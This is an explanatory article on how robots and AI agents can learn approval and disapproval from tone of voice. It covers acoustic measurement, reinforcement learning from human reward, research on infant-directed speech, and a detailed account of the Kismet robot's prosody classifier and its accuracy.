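# Tone of voice as approval and disapproval in training robots and AI agents

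## What tone of voice carries and how a learning machine uses approval

People who teach a robot or software agent by talking to it praise and scold with prosody (the pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality of speech) as well as with words. Since around 2000, a few research groups have built machines meant to learn from prosody, and others have tested whether it is regular enough to learn from by recording people as they teach a robot.

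Suppose a household robot puts a cup in the sink, but its owner wants cups on the shelf. She says "no", briefly and quietly. The next day the robot tips a full cup over a laptop, and she says "no" again, louder, higher and sharper. Speech-to-text software transcribes both as "no". A learning algorithm needs a number for each event, and the owner would presumably want the numbers to differ, perhaps −0.2 for the sink and −1 for the laptop.

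### Measuring a voice

A microphone samples air pressure thousands of times a second. Software groups the samples into short overlapping frames and computes a few measures on each, such as pitch or loudness. Eyben, Scherer and colleagues (2016) proposed a standard list of these measures in *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS) for Voice Research*. They use 60-millisecond frames for pitch and 20-millisecond frames for loudness, and start a new frame every 10 milliseconds. A "no" that lasts 400 milliseconds therefore gives about 35 pitch readings.

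Pitch, or fundamental frequency, is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, in hertz. A program measures it by finding how often the waveform repeats. At 100 hertz the pattern recurs every 10 milliseconds, so a 60-millisecond frame holds six repeats. The "s" of "yes" has no pitch because the vocal folds do not vibrate during it. Breazeal and Aryananda (2002), in *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech*, set the pitch of frames like this to zero and left the zeros out of their averages so that hissing consonants would not count as drops in pitch.

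Energy is the power of the recorded sound, the measurable counterpart of loudness. Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, compute it as the mean of the squared samples. They also use the mean of the absolute values, which they call loudness:

energy = (x₁² + … + x_N²) / N

loudness = (|x₁| + … + |x_N|) / N

For the four samples 0.1, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.2, energy is 0.045 and loudness is 0.2. If the speaker doubles the amplitude, loudness doubles to 0.4 and energy quadruples to 0.18. She can produce the same change by stepping closer to the microphone, which is a problem for a robot that moves around a room. Eyben and colleagues instead estimate perceived loudness, weighting each frequency band by the ear's sensitivity to it, but distance affects that measure too.

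Duration is the time between the start and end of a word, and speech-to-text software usually supplies both times. In longer utterances, the number of voiced stretches per second gives a rough speaking rate. Two people can say a word at the same pitch and loudness but differ in voice quality, for example if one sounds hoarse. The usual measures of voice quality are jitter (how much the length of one vibration differs from the next), shimmer (how much the peak height differs from one vibration to the next) and the harmonics-to-noise ratio (the proportion of regular vibration to noise). *Improving Speech Enhancement through Fine-Grained Speech Characteristics* (2022) links jitter and shimmer to a breathy or harsh voice, and the harmonics-to-noise ratio to a raspy one.

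A program then reduces all the frames of an utterance to summary numbers, such as the mean pitch, its range, and how steeply it rises and falls. The basic Geneva list has 62 of these numbers, and the extended list has 88.

### Excitement and approval

Researchers commonly place an emotional voice on two scales. Valence is how positive or negative the speaker's state is, and arousal is how excited or calm it is. Anger and delight are far apart in valence but close in arousal, and they sound alike because of how the body responds. Breazeal and Aryananda explain that in fear, anger or joy, the sympathetic nervous system raises the heart rate and the air pressure below the vocal folds, and speech becomes faster, louder and higher in pitch. So the "no!" of the owner with the wet laptop sounds much like the "no!" of someone who can't believe that the robot has finally got a cup onto the shelf.

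Praise can also be quiet. *Good vibrations*, a review of positive emotions in the voice, found that joy and amusement are expressed at a higher pitch and more loudly than pleasure and contentment. A program that recognizes praise only in a high, loud voice will miss the approval of a trainer who is merely satisfied.

Anger and delight differ acoustically in some ways. *The Sound of Emotional Prosody* (Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell, 2024) summarises a 1996 study in which hot anger was expressed in a high, bright voice with limited pitch fluctuation, and elation in a high voice with somewhat more fluctuation. But the paper reports no consensus in later research on what any specific emotion sounds like. This is partly because of the recordings used. Acted speech differs acoustically from spontaneous speech, and a speaker's culture affects how their voice expresses emotion. Researchers also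 often discard recordings whose emotion a small panel of listeners failed to recognise, which leaves the more stereotyped ones.

Eyben and colleagues measured the gap between the two scales by training classifiers to sort recordings into high or low arousal and, separately, into positive or negative valence. They tested the classifiers on speakers who were not in the training data. With the extended Geneva list, the classifiers averaged 79.7% on arousal and 66.4% on valence over five databases.

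The baseline for these scores is the chance level, the score of a program that ignores the sound, which is 50% here. Eyben and colleagues take the percentage correct within each class and average the two, so a program that always answers "positive" gets 100% on one class, 0% on the other, and 50% overall. On a plain count of correct answers, the same program would score 80% if eight recordings in ten were positive. With five classes, the chance level of the averaged score is 20%.

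Adding measurements hardly helped with valence; a set of 6,373 of them reached an average of 67.2%. Results also varied widely between databases. With the best set for each database, the valence score was 86.7% on sentences performed by German actors and 54.1% on guests of a German talk show, although Eyben and colleagues do not regard the talk-show material as representative for valence. A sixth database, not included in the average, is closer to teaching a machine. In it, German schoolchildren gave orders to AIBO, Sony's robot dog, while a hidden operator sometimes made the dog disobey. The best score there was about 76%. The two classes were negative speech and everything else, including neutral speech, so the score measures how well displeasure was detected and does not show whether a program could have told the children's praise from their ordinary commands.

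### Learning from a number

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. At each moment the program is in a state, such as a robot standing in the kitchen with a cup in its gripper. It takes an action, such as putting the cup in the sink, and receives a reward, a number that is higher for better outcomes. The program chooses its action in each state using a rule called a policy, which it adjusts to collect as much reward as possible over time.

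One of the most common methods is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in his thesis of 1989. In the simplest version the program keeps a table with an entry Q(s,a) for every state s and action a, its estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes that action there. After each action it shifts the entry towards what happened:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the robot's new state, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest entry for that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate, and *Generating Triangulations and Fibrations with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives 0.1 as a commonly used value.

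Let the entry for putting the cup in the sink be 0.5, the best entry for the next state 0.4, α 0.1 and γ 0.9. The owner says "no" sharply and the robot translates this as −1. The new entry is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.386.

If the robot had translated a milder "no" as −0.2, the entry would have fallen only to 0.466. Both tones make the sink less attractive, but the harsh one has more than three times the effect.

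The calculation assumes that the robot applies the reward to the right action. If the robot begins a new action every half second and its owner needs a second to react, her "no" arrives two actions late. The robot then has to work out which recent action she meant, which is called the credit assignment problem. Slow recognition of her tone adds to the delay, and Breazeal and Aryananda warned that long delays could reinforce the wrong action and confuse the training.

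### Rewards that come from people

Evaluative feedback is a signal that a behaviour was good or bad, as distinct from an instruction about what to do. Human reward is the number that a machine assigns to a person's evaluative feedback. A reward function programmed by an engineer is fixed, so the same action in the same state always gets the same number, whereas human reward may vary. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a method from 2011 that nonetheless treats feedback as an ordinary reward. The trainer gives +0.5 or −0.5, and silence counts as 0. The learner acquired useful policies while the feedback was consistent, and worse ones when it became inconsistent.

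*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a method called Advise, which allows for inconsistent feedback by treating the trainer as right only with some probability C. If C is 0.8 and an action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, one "good" raises the probability that it is right to 0.8, and a second, independent "good" raises it to 0.94. The same calculation could include errors in recognising tone. If a trainer judges correctly 90% of the time and a recogniser that labels her tone as approval or disapproval is correct 80% of the time, the combined C is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74, since two errors cancel out.

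There is a deeper difference, which is that people judge a learner against what they have come to expect of it. Reinforcement learning has a quantity for this. The value V(s) is the total reward to expect from state s if the learner carries on with its policy, and the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the advantage of an action as

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Suppose the shelf has a Q of 0.8 and the sink 0.4. If a robot picks each half the time, V is 0.6, so the advantage is +0.2 for the shelf and −0.2 for the sink. Once the robot picks the shelf nine times in ten, V is 0.76, and the advantages become +0.04 and −0.36. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) proposes the advantage as a good model of the feedback people give. If that is right, a trainer's praise fades as the robot improves, and her scolding of the now rare mistake grows harsher.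 A Q-learner that treated the fading praise as ordinary reward would lower its estimate of the shelf, although the shelf was as good a choice as before.

Knierim and colleagues compute the advantage against the best possible policy instead of the learner's current one. V is then 0.8 throughout, the shelf scores 0, the sink scores −0.4, and no action ever scores above zero.

### One speaker's average and another's

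All of this presupposes that the robot can tell a raised voice from a normal one, and a reading in hertz does not settle that. Imagine a "no" at 180 hertz. One speaker averages 120 hertz with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 20. Another averages 210 with a standard deviation of 25. Speaker normalisation expresses each reading as its distance from the speaker's own average, in that speaker's standard deviations:

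(180 − 120) / 20 = +3.0

(180 − 210) / 25 = −1.2

The same sound is far above the usual voice of one person and somewhat below that of the other.

The robot needs recordings of a speaker to compute the average. Knierim and colleagues had each teacher read a short paragraph aloud, for about 30 seconds, before the lesson. This is quick and easy, but people don't talk to a robot the way they read a paragraph, so some of the measured distance may reflect the change of situation. An average taken from the lesson itself can make the distance too small, because if the owner scolds for the whole first hour, the robot will treat scolding as her normal voice. The figures from Eyben and colleagues above also depend on normalisation for each speaker. Their classifiers had no labelled examples from the test speakers, but the normalisation used those speakers' recordings, which a robot that has just met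 someone doesn't have.

A speaker-dependent recogniser trains on the voice of the person who will use it, while a speaker-independent one trains on other people's voices. Breazeal and Aryananda note that speaker-dependent systems typically reach higher accuracy, and think they suit a personal robot, which should be tuned to its owner anyway. But the owner has to provide examples of her approval and disapproval, and somebody has to label them correctly, before the robot can learn anything else from her tone.

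### Reversals and misses

Two recognisers with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well they train a robot, depending on whether their errors are reversals or misses. A reversal mistakes approval for disapproval or vice versa. A miss mistakes either one for neutral speech or fails to detect it. Breazeal and Aryananda argued that a miss is better than a reversal for teaching a robot, and the update rule supports this. In the sink example, a correctly recognised "no" moved the entry from 0.5 to 0.386. A miss, with a reward of 0, gives 0.486. A reversal, with a reward of +1, gives 0.586, so the robot prefers the sink more than it did before she spoke.

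The difference between missing a scolding and mistaking it for praise grows over many lessons. Suppose two recognisers each read 60% of scoldings correctly, giving a reward of −1. The first misses the other 40%, giving 0, so the average reward for a scolded action is −0.6. The second mistakes the other 40% for praise, giving +1, so the average is −0.2. The second recogniser's rewards also vary more, around a much weaker average. If the errors are independent, a learner using it needs about 36 times as many scoldings to be equally sure that the action is bad. Misses only slow learning down, but if a recogniser mistakes more scoldings for praise than it reads correctly, the robot learns the opposite of the lesson.

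Real errors are probably not independent. A recogniser that misreads one person's sarcasm or laughter will tend to misread it every time, so more lessons from that person won't average the mistake away.

### Three questions for each experiment

To show that a program can recognise approval and disapproval in tone of voice, researchers need to demonstrate accuracy well above chance on voices and situations like those in which the machine will work. They also need to count reversals, where the program mistakes approval for disapproval or vice versa, separately from misses, where it detects neither.

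A recogniser can classify a tone of voice correctly and still give the learner a wrong reward, because the tone may not express approval or disapproval of what the machine just did. In *Prosody for Intuitive Robotic Interface Design*, Sanoubari, Iscen and colleagues (2024) asked ten team members to talk a four-legged robot through an obstacle course while a human operator steered it according to what they seemed to want. Participants sometimes said "nice" to mean "keep going" and sometimes to mean "stop", and the operator could tell which from the tone. As the robot came close to a cone, one participant went from calm directions to a hurried string of "left". The voice was high in arousal but carried an urgent instruction, so a robot that equated excitement with disapproval would have recorded a punishment. The study is qualitative and its participants regularly operated such robots, so it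 shows that these uses of tone occur but not how common they are among other people.

Comparing the same learner on the same task with and without tone of voice tests whether a machine can learn from tone. If the trainer also speaks words, the learner without tone should still receive them, because "good" and "no" already convey most of the approval or disapproval.

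## Parents' speech to infants: approval without words

Adults praise and scold babies who don't yet know any words. Psychologists call the way adults talk to babies infant-directed speech, or motherese, and had studied it for years before engineers tried to build robots that respond to praise. The robots of the late 1990s were in much the same position. Breazeal and Aryananda thought robots were still a long way from understanding language but could already pick up a speaker's feelings from prosody.

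They started from infant-directed speech because intentions are much easier to recognise in it. They note that even human adults struggle to tell what a speaker intends in speech between adults when the words are removed. Speakers also need no training to use infant-directed speech. Werker, Pegg and McLeod (1994) list studies in which parents, adults without children, strangers and even preschool children changed their voices when they spoke to a baby. These speakers also exaggerate their facial expressions and move their bodies rhythmically, which gives a baby cues that a robot with only a microphone cannot detect.

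*Motherese in Interaction*, a systematic review, reports that parents use shorter, simpler utterances with infants, often just a single word or a name. They speak more slowly, pause for longer, and repeat the same melodies. Their average pitch rises and, in most studies, so does their pitch range.

### Four melodies

These are general features of talk to babies, and a robot that detected them would know only that someone was addressing it as a baby. To learn from praise it needs differences within the style. Anne Fernald, a psychologist at Stanford University, and other researchers found such differences in several languages. Breazeal and Aryananda summarise them as four pitch contours, each with its own purpose:

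- **Approval** ("Good girl!") has an exaggerated rise and fall in pitch, and the voice stays loud at the peak.
- **Prohibition** ("Don't do that!") is low in pitch and loud, and comes in short, separate bursts.
- **Attention**, which the parent uses to make the baby look or respond, has a rising pitch.
- **Comfort**, for a baby in distress, has a falling pitch. It is lower and varies less than approval, and the utterances are shorter.

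Average pitch and pitch range can't separate all four kinds of speech: approval, prohibition, calls for attention and soothing. If a call for attention slides from 200 to 300 hertz and a soothing phrase slides from 300 to 200, both average 250 hertz and span 100 hertz, so a program must also measure the direction of the slide. Approval and prohibition are both loud, so loudness does little to separate them, but pitch and rhythm should separate them well.

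That would keep a robot from confusing anger with delight. But parents prohibit in a low pitch, whereas anger raises the pitch of the voice. Both can be true if a parent who says "don't do that" is mostly warning the baby and isn't furious. An owner whose robot has just soaked her laptop may well be furious, and a program that identifies disapproval by its low pitch could then miss the scolding that matters most.

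### Adults who hear the melody alone

The effects that researchers attribute to the melody of a parent's speech could instead come from the words. Fernald tested this in 1989 with recordings of mothers speaking to babies for different purposes, such as getting attention, showing approval or giving comfort. She filtered the recordings so that listeners could hear the intonation but not make out the words, then asked adults to identify what each mother intended.

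Listeners could identify the mothers' intentions from intonation, whether or not they had experience with infants. They also did better with speech to infants than with speech to adults. *Prosodic Cues Support Inferences About the Question's Pedagogical Intent* (2025) still cites this result as evidence that intentions are clearer in infant-directed speech. The same filtering removed the words from both kinds of recording, so the advantage must come from how the mothers spoke.

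The task is easier than a robot's in one respect, because a listener who knows that each recording expresses one of a few intentions only has to pick the best match. Most remarks a robot hears in a kitchen express none of those intentions, so it also has to detect the ones that do.

### What babies do with it

Adults have had a lifetime of practice with tone of voice, so their success doesn't show that a learner without language can use it. Fernald's later experiments, published as *Approval and disapproval* (1993), tested 120 five-month-olds. The babies heard infant-directed approvals and prohibitions in English, nonsense English, and three unfamiliar languages (German, Italian and Japanese). They also heard both kinds of message in English as spoken to adults.

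Fernald measured how long the babies looked towards the side the sound came from, and whether their faces showed positive or negative emotion. Looking time didn't differ consistently between approval and prohibition, but facial expressions did. The babies smiled more at approvals, and when they looked upset, it was more often in response to a prohibition. This held for German, Italian, English and nonsense English, but not for Japanese. When the speech was addressed to adults, the babies' expressions didn't differ between approval and prohibition.

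The looking-time result conflicts with a 1990 study by Papoušek and colleagues, which, as Werker and colleagues note, found that four-month-olds looked longer when they heard approving vocalisations. Looking time is also an ambiguous measure here, because a baby may stare at something pleasant or alarming. The facial expressions are closer to what a robot needs, which is to tell good from bad.

Fernald describes the differences in expression as small, though statistically significant. A small difference can be convincing when researchers average it over many babies and recordings, but still be of little use to a robot, which has to decide each time its owner speaks whether that utterance was praise.

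The failure in Japanese may have occurred because the Japanese mothers made the two tones less distinct, or because they made a clear difference that babies used to English couldn't hear. In the first case, any recogniser would have trouble with these speakers. In the second, a recogniser trained on Japanese speech could do well, and only one trained on English would fail. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because English was the only language tested that the babies knew.

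A baby who smiles at a tone has not necessarily learned from it. A 2003 experiment by Mumme and Fernald comes closer to showing learning. Twelve-month-olds explored a toy less after a recorded actress had spoken in a fearful voice than after she had spoken more neutrally. However, the voice expressed fear, which is a different message from disapproval.

### Other languages and cultures

If the contours are part of human nature, a manufacturer could build one recogniser and sell it everywhere. Linguists looked for common features early on. The review *Vocal communication across cultures* describes how Ferguson compared infant-directed speech in six languages, including Arabic, Comanche and Marathi, and later in 15. He studied mostly vocabulary and pronunciation and made few acoustic measurements.

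Fernald, Taeschner and colleagues (1989) measured the sound of parents' speech in *A cross-language study of prosodic modifications in mothers' and fathers' speech*. They found common patterns of intonation across languages, but also variations specific to each language, and warned that results from American English don't necessarily hold for other cultures.

Even raised pitch has exceptions. Bernstein Ratner and Pye (1984), in *Higher pitch in BT is not universal* ("BT" is baby talk), recorded three mothers who spoke Quiche Mayan. The mothers spoke to their children at the same pitch they used with adults or slightly lower, while American mothers in a comparison group raised their pitch by 35 to 70 hertz. Three mothers are a very small sample, but one sound counterexample is enough to disprove a claim about every culture. But the study measured overall pitch, so Quiche mothers may still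 use a distinct melody for approval.

For *Recognizing Intentions in Infant-Directed Speech*, Bryant and Barrett (2007) recorded English-speaking mothers expressing prohibition, approval, comfort and attention, both as if to their own children and as if to an adult. They then played the recordings to Shuar adults in a village in Ecuador who didn't speak English. The Shuar live by hunting and small-scale farming.

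According to the Association for Psychological Science, which published the study, the listeners distinguished speech to infants from speech to adults 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also reliably recognised the four intentions in both styles, but did significantly better with infant-directed speech.

Listeners can therefore recognise these intentions without knowing the language or coming from a similar culture. But all the speakers were English-speaking mothers, so the study can't show whether Shuar parents produce the same melodies. That question matters more for a robot, because its owners will speak to it as their own cultures have taught them. The mothers were also speaking as if to a child, and people who act out approval on request may make it clearer than they would in everyday life.

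### Recordings from a whole day at home

In *Pitch characteristics of real-world infant-directed speech vary with pragmatic context*, Neer, Brahmbhatt and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,607 clips of adult speech, 2,210 of them addressed to infants. The clips came from recorders that 60 North American infants, aged 3 to 20 months, each wore for a day. Listeners labelled each clip by its purpose, such as giving information, asking a question, comforting or giving a command.

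Pitch was higher in speech to infants overall, but much of the effect came from women. When women gave information, their average pitch was about half a standard deviation higher to infants than to adults. For men the difference was 0.08 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Everyday exchanges such as greetings showed the same pattern. A robot that responds only to raised pitch would therefore probably miss more of what men say to it than of what women say.

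Two results fit poorly with the four contours. Comforting speech varied more in pitch than other speech to infants, although earlier studies had found that it varied less. Commands to infants didn't differ significantly from commands to adults in average pitch or pitch variation. That comparison is weak, because only 43 of the 392 commands were addressed to adults. But commands also didn't stand out on either measure when Neer and colleagues compared the different kinds of speech to infants.

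The study doesn't show that the low-pitched "don't do that" is rare in real homes. It had no separate category for prohibition or approval, and it counted both "give me the ball" and "don't touch" as commands. Every clip was at least one second long, which excludes a quick "no!" on its own. The study measured the average pitch and its spread, which wouldn't pick up a rise and fall or a series of short bursts.

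The labels are also a problem, because listeners judged whether a clip was addressed to an infant by how it sounded. They could easily have labeled a father speaking to his baby in his normal voice as speaking to an adult. Such errors make the two styles look more distinct than they are, so it is more surprising that commands showed no difference.

### Sorting parents' speech by machine

Engineers took up the problem in the 1990s. Breazeal and Aryananda mention two programs that came before the one they built for their robot Kismet. Roy and Pentland's program (1996) separated approval from disapproval in speech to children. Slaney and McRoberts's BabyEars (1998) sorted speech to infants into praise, prohibition and bids for attention.

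The third class matters for teaching. With only two classes, every error is a reversal. With three, some of the errors fall on attention, which carries no reward, so they do no more harm than a miss. Suppose that both kinds of program recognise 70% of scoldings, that scolding is worth −1 and praise +1, and that the three-class program divides its errors equally between praise and attention. The average reward for a scolded action is then

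two classes: 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (+1) = −0.40

three classes: 0.7 × (−1) + 0.15 × (+1) + 0.15 × 0 = −0.55

Both programs are right equally often, but the second gives the learner a clearer signal. A score of 70% is also better with three classes, where chance is 33%, than with two.

Neither set of classes includes neutral speech. If a parent tells a visitor that the milk is in the fridge, a program of this kind has to classify the remark as praise, prohibition or, at best, a bid for attention. This problem would arise all day in a home, though it doesn't arise in a test that contains only clear examples of each class.

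### From babies to machines

The tone seems to be readable largely because it is exaggerated. Fernald's infants reacted differently to approval and prohibition only in infant-directed speech, and adult listeners also read its tone better, both in her filtered recordings and in Ecuador. People teaching a machine may not exaggerate. Breazeal and Aryananda made their robot look and behave like a very young creature, in the hope that people would talk to it like one. People have no such reason to exaggerate to a warehouse robot or a program on a laptop, and some may be unwilling to use baby talk in front of others. Ferguson had already noted that cultures differ in their attitudes to baby talk in public.

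A machine that recognised the four intentions perfectly would still have to work out what they imply about its actions. Parents use these tones largely to change the baby's state. Fernald argues that the contours directly make a child calmer or more alert, or more inclined to approach or avoid something unfamiliar. A father may say "good girl!" with a clear rise and fall because he wants his daughter to stay cheerful while he puts her coat on, even though she has done nothing to earn it. A robot in her place would raise its estimate of the value of whatever it happened to be doing.

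The timing of prohibitions makes them hard to match to the right action, because parents often say "don't!" to stop something before it happens. If a robot reaches for a hot pan, its owner shouts, and it pulls its arm back, a learning algorithm that assigns −1 to the latest action will penalize pulling back. It should have treated the shout as a judgement on the reaching, or as an instruction to stop.

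The four contours also don't indicate the degree of approval or disapproval. "Prohibition" covers both the cup in the sink and the cup over the laptop, so a robot that detects only the category has to assign both the same reward. To choose between −0.2 and −1, it would need a measure of how strongly the owner disapproved, but the listeners in these experiments only had to identify the intention.

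## Kismet: recognising praise and prohibition

Breazeal and Aryananda built a recogniser for the four melodies of parents' speech and installed it in Kismet, a robotic head at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kismet was about one and a half times the size of an adult's head. Motors moved its neck, eyes, ears, eyebrows, eyelids and lips, and it babbled instead of speaking. The recogniser sorted each utterance into approval, prohibition, attention, soothing or neutral speech, a category the two earlier programs lacked.

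### Recordings and measurements

The training recordings came from two women who often interacted with Kismet and whom Breazeal and Aryananda call its caregivers. Each woman expressed all five intentions to the robot while wearing a wireless microphone. The microphone stayed at about the same distance from her mouth, so stepping closer to the robot didn't change the measured energy. After discarding recordings with very loud noises, such as slamming doors, the researchers had 726 utterances, about 145 for each class.

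Many pitch errors remained above 500 hertz even after the program had set unvoiced frames to zero. Breazeal and Aryananda assumed that real pitch moves fairly smoothly, so they divided each utterance's readings into ten bands. If a few readings were very high, the rest were much lower and none lay in between, they treated the high ones as noise. This method would remove three stray readings at 520 hertz from a phrase spoken at 180 to 250 hertz, but it would keep all the readings from a cry of delight that climbed from 250 to 520, because some would fall in the bands in between.

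They then reduced each utterance to 12 numbers. Seven described pitch: its mean, variance, maximum, minimum and range, the average change from one frame to the next, and the average size of that change. The other five were the mean, variance, range, maximum and minimum of energy. None of the 12 described the shape of a melody, such as a rise followed by a fall.

To turn these numbers into a decision, they used Gaussian mixture models, which describe the data of each class as a sum of bell-shaped clouds:

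p(x) = π₁ f₁(x) + … + π_k f_k(x)

Here x is the list of measurements for one utterance, each f is one cloud, and the weights π add up to 1. The value p(x) is high where the training utterances of a class lie close together. The classifier assigns a new utterance to the class whose mixture gives it the highest value, so one that scores 0.004 for prohibition and 0.001 for neutral speech is classed as prohibition.

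The program chose the number of clouds by checking their kurtosis, which measures how much of the data lies far from the centre. A bell-shaped cloud in d dimensions has an expected kurtosis of d(d + 2), or 8 for two measurements. If the measured kurtosis was too far from the expected value, the program added another cloud.

### Why pitch and energy were not enough

Breazeal and Aryananda first tried one classifier for all five classes. They trained it on part of the recordings, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times for each set of measurements. *Recognition of Affective Intent in Robot-Directed Speech*, a longer account of the same work, reports that they tried all 66 pairs of measurements. The classifier labelled 32.7% of utterances correctly with the worst pair and 72.1% with the best, which was mean pitch and energy variance.

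On a graph of those two measurements, prohibitions form a cluster with low pitch and high energy variance. Their energy probably varies so much because they come in short bursts, with the level jumping at "don't", dropping, and jumping again at "that". Soothing speech is also low in pitch, but it is quiet throughout and its energy varies little. Approval and attention share a cluster with high pitch and high energy variance. Neutral speech is low in pitch and falls into two groups, one inside the soothing cluster and one between soothing and prohibition.

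Using five measurements raised the score to 78.8%, but adding a sixth, the maximum pitch, lowered it to 61.5%. The scores also became much less stable from one repetition to the next. A likely reason is that a more complicated model has more to estimate from the same 145 or so examples of each class. Even the best version misclassified 29% of approvals and 34% of neutral utterances, compared with 8.5% of prohibitions.

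### Sorting in stages

Breazeal and Aryananda therefore split the decision into stages, each with its own small classifier and the measurements that suited it.

The program first used the maximum, range and variance of energy, a measure of loudness, to separate soothing and quiet neutral speech from everything else. It was right 93.6% of the time.

For a quiet utterance, the program then chose between soothing and neutral. Soothing speech has a smooth, falling melody, whereas neutral speech in these recordings was flatter and choppier. The program counted the unbroken stretches of pitch, measured their average and minimum length, and fitted a straight line to the melody after its highest point to see whether the pitch fell. Using these measurements and the energy range, it chose correctly 80.3% of the time.

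Kismet's classifier sorted loud utterances into prohibition, neutral speech, and a combined class of approval and attention. It used mean pitch, pitch variance and energy variance, and was 92.1% accurate.

The program then had to split the combined class of approval and calls for attention. Both are high and loud, so averages can't separate them, but the pitch of approval should rise and then fall. The program fitted a curve to each stretch of pitch and looked for a steep rise followed by a steep fall. It recorded the length of the longest stretch with this pattern, or zero if there was none. Together with pitch variance, this measurement separated approval from attention 70.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

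One drawback of the stages is that the program can't revise its first decision. Once it has classified an utterance as quiet, it can only label it soothing or neutral. It can't recognise a softly spoken "good robot" as approval, however clear the melody, or a softly spoken "no" as prohibition.

### A test on familiar voices

The small classifiers had used different portions of the original recordings, so Breazeal and Aryananda tested the staged classifier on 371 new utterances from the same two women. It classified 304 of them correctly, or 81.94%. The average over the five classes is almost the same, and chance is 20%. The table below shows how many utterances of each kind the program recognised and how it classified the rest.

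| Speaker's intention | Recognised correctly | Mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | 78 of 80 (97.5%) | attention (1), neutral (1) |
| Neutral | 52 of 62 (83.9%) | attention (4), approval (3), soothing (3) |
| Soothing | 55 of 68 (80.9%) | neutral (13) |
| Approval | 64 of 84 (76.2%) | attention (15), soothing (5) |
| Attention | 55 of 77 (71.4%) | approval (21), neutral (1) |

The published score for attention is 74.32%, but 55 out of 77 is 71.4%.

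Breazeal and Aryananda credit the melody measurements with a significant improvement on the difficult classes, but the evidence is weak. The single classifier had scored 78% on a different set of 200 utterances, and a difference of four percentage points between samples of this size could easily be chance. Recognition of attention shows no improvement once the percentage is corrected.

The program never confused approval with prohibition. It missed two of the 80 prohibitions, labelling one as attention and one as neutral. It missed 20 approvals, labelling 15 as attention and five as soothing. If a learner received +1 for each utterance labelled as approval, −1 for each labelled as prohibition and 0 for any other label, the average reward would be −0.975 for actual prohibitions and +0.76 for actual approvals.

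This was partly by design, because Breazeal and Aryananda preferred the program to miss praise or prohibition rather than mistake one for the other. They wanted it to recognise either only when the speaker sounded as if she meant it, and to treat weaker expressions as neutral. Pitch also helped, since praise was high and prohibition was low, with little overlap.

The classifier did make a different kind of harmful error by labelling 21 of the 77 calls for attention as approval. A learner that used these labels would receive an average reward of +0.27 whenever its owner called it, whatever it was doing.

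### New speakers

Breazeal and Aryananda then asked five women, aged 23 to 54, to talk to Kismet in English, Russian, French, German and Indonesian. They describe the women as naive subjects, but according to *Recognition of Affective Intent in Robot-Directed Speech*, the Indonesian speaker was one of Kismet's caregivers.

Each woman tried to convey approval, prohibition, attention and soothing, and signalled when she felt she had succeeded. The sessions produced 266 usable utterances. An observer labelled each utterance and, unless it was neutral, rated how strongly it was expressed.

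| Strength | Approval | Attention | Prohibition | Soothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 14 of 18 (77.8%) | 8 of 20 (40.0%) | 20 of 23 (87.0%) | 16 of 26 (61.5%) |
| Medium | 8 of 20 (40.0%) | 14 of 24 (58.3%) | 12 of 36 (33.3%) | 8 of 16 (50.0%) |
| Weak | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | 7 of 16 (43.8%) | 6 of 20 (30.0%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

The published table gives 72.2% for strong approval, which would be 13 of 18, but its counts show 14. The classifier recognised 24 of the 29 neutral utterances.

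Breazeal and Aryananda conclude that the classifier performs very well on the new speakers, except on soothing and attention. That is fair for strong praise and strong prohibition, but the classifier was right on 138 of all 266 utterances, or 52%. Its accuracy on prohibition fell from 86.96% for strong expressions to 33.33% for medium ones, half of which it classified as neutral.

Even so, the table shows no reversals. One medium-strength prohibition is missing from its row, but Breazeal and Aryananda state that the program never mistook a strongly positive or negative intention for its opposite. Finding no reversals among the two tests' 295 approvals and prohibitions is consistent with a true reversal rate of up to about 1%, or more if one person's utterances tend to produce the same error.

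The recogniser gives only a category, so every prohibition it detects would be worth −1. But it detects strong prohibitions more often than medium ones, so over many lessons the average reward would be −0.87 for a strong scolding and −0.33 for a medium one. The cup over the laptop would therefore be punished more heavily on average than the cup in the sink. The scale is crude, because weak prohibitions would average −0.30, almost the same as medium ones. It also works only over many lessons, because for any one mild "no" the learner would get either the full punishment or nothing.

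Many of the misclassified soothing utterances were really soft approvals, with a rise and fall in pitch but little energy. Many calls for attention contained the name "Kismet", which the speakers said with a rise and fall that the program confused with the melody of praise. "Hello" and "hey" had the same effect.

The classifier labelled 27 of the 60 calls for attention in this test as approval and one as prohibition. With the same rewards as before, calling the robot would earn +0.43 on average, slightly more than medium-strength praise at +0.40. Breazeal and Aryananda thought that separating approval from attention well would be very difficult without also recognising the words.

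### How far the results reach

All five women exaggerated their tone when they spoke to Kismet, and spoke quite differently to the experimenters. Breazeal and Aryananda attribute this to the robot's infant-like appearance and behaviour. They had informally noticed the same tendency in men and in children of about 12, though men were often more reserved. They did not compare Kismet with a robot that looked like an adult or a machine, so its appearance may not have been the cause. The women had also been asked to express an intention, which could encourage exaggeration in front of any robot.

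A later analysis gives some idea of how much the exaggeration helped. Shami and Verhelst (2007), in *An evaluation of the robustness of existing supervised machine learning approaches*, tested classifiers on an enlarged set of 1,002 Kismet recordings from three women, whose speech they describe as sounding acted and generally rather strongly expressed. The classifiers were right on 81% to 87% of the recordings. The same methods were right on only 62% to 69% of the BabyEars recordings, in which six mothers and six fathers talked naturally to their infants, even though BabyEars had three classes instead of five.

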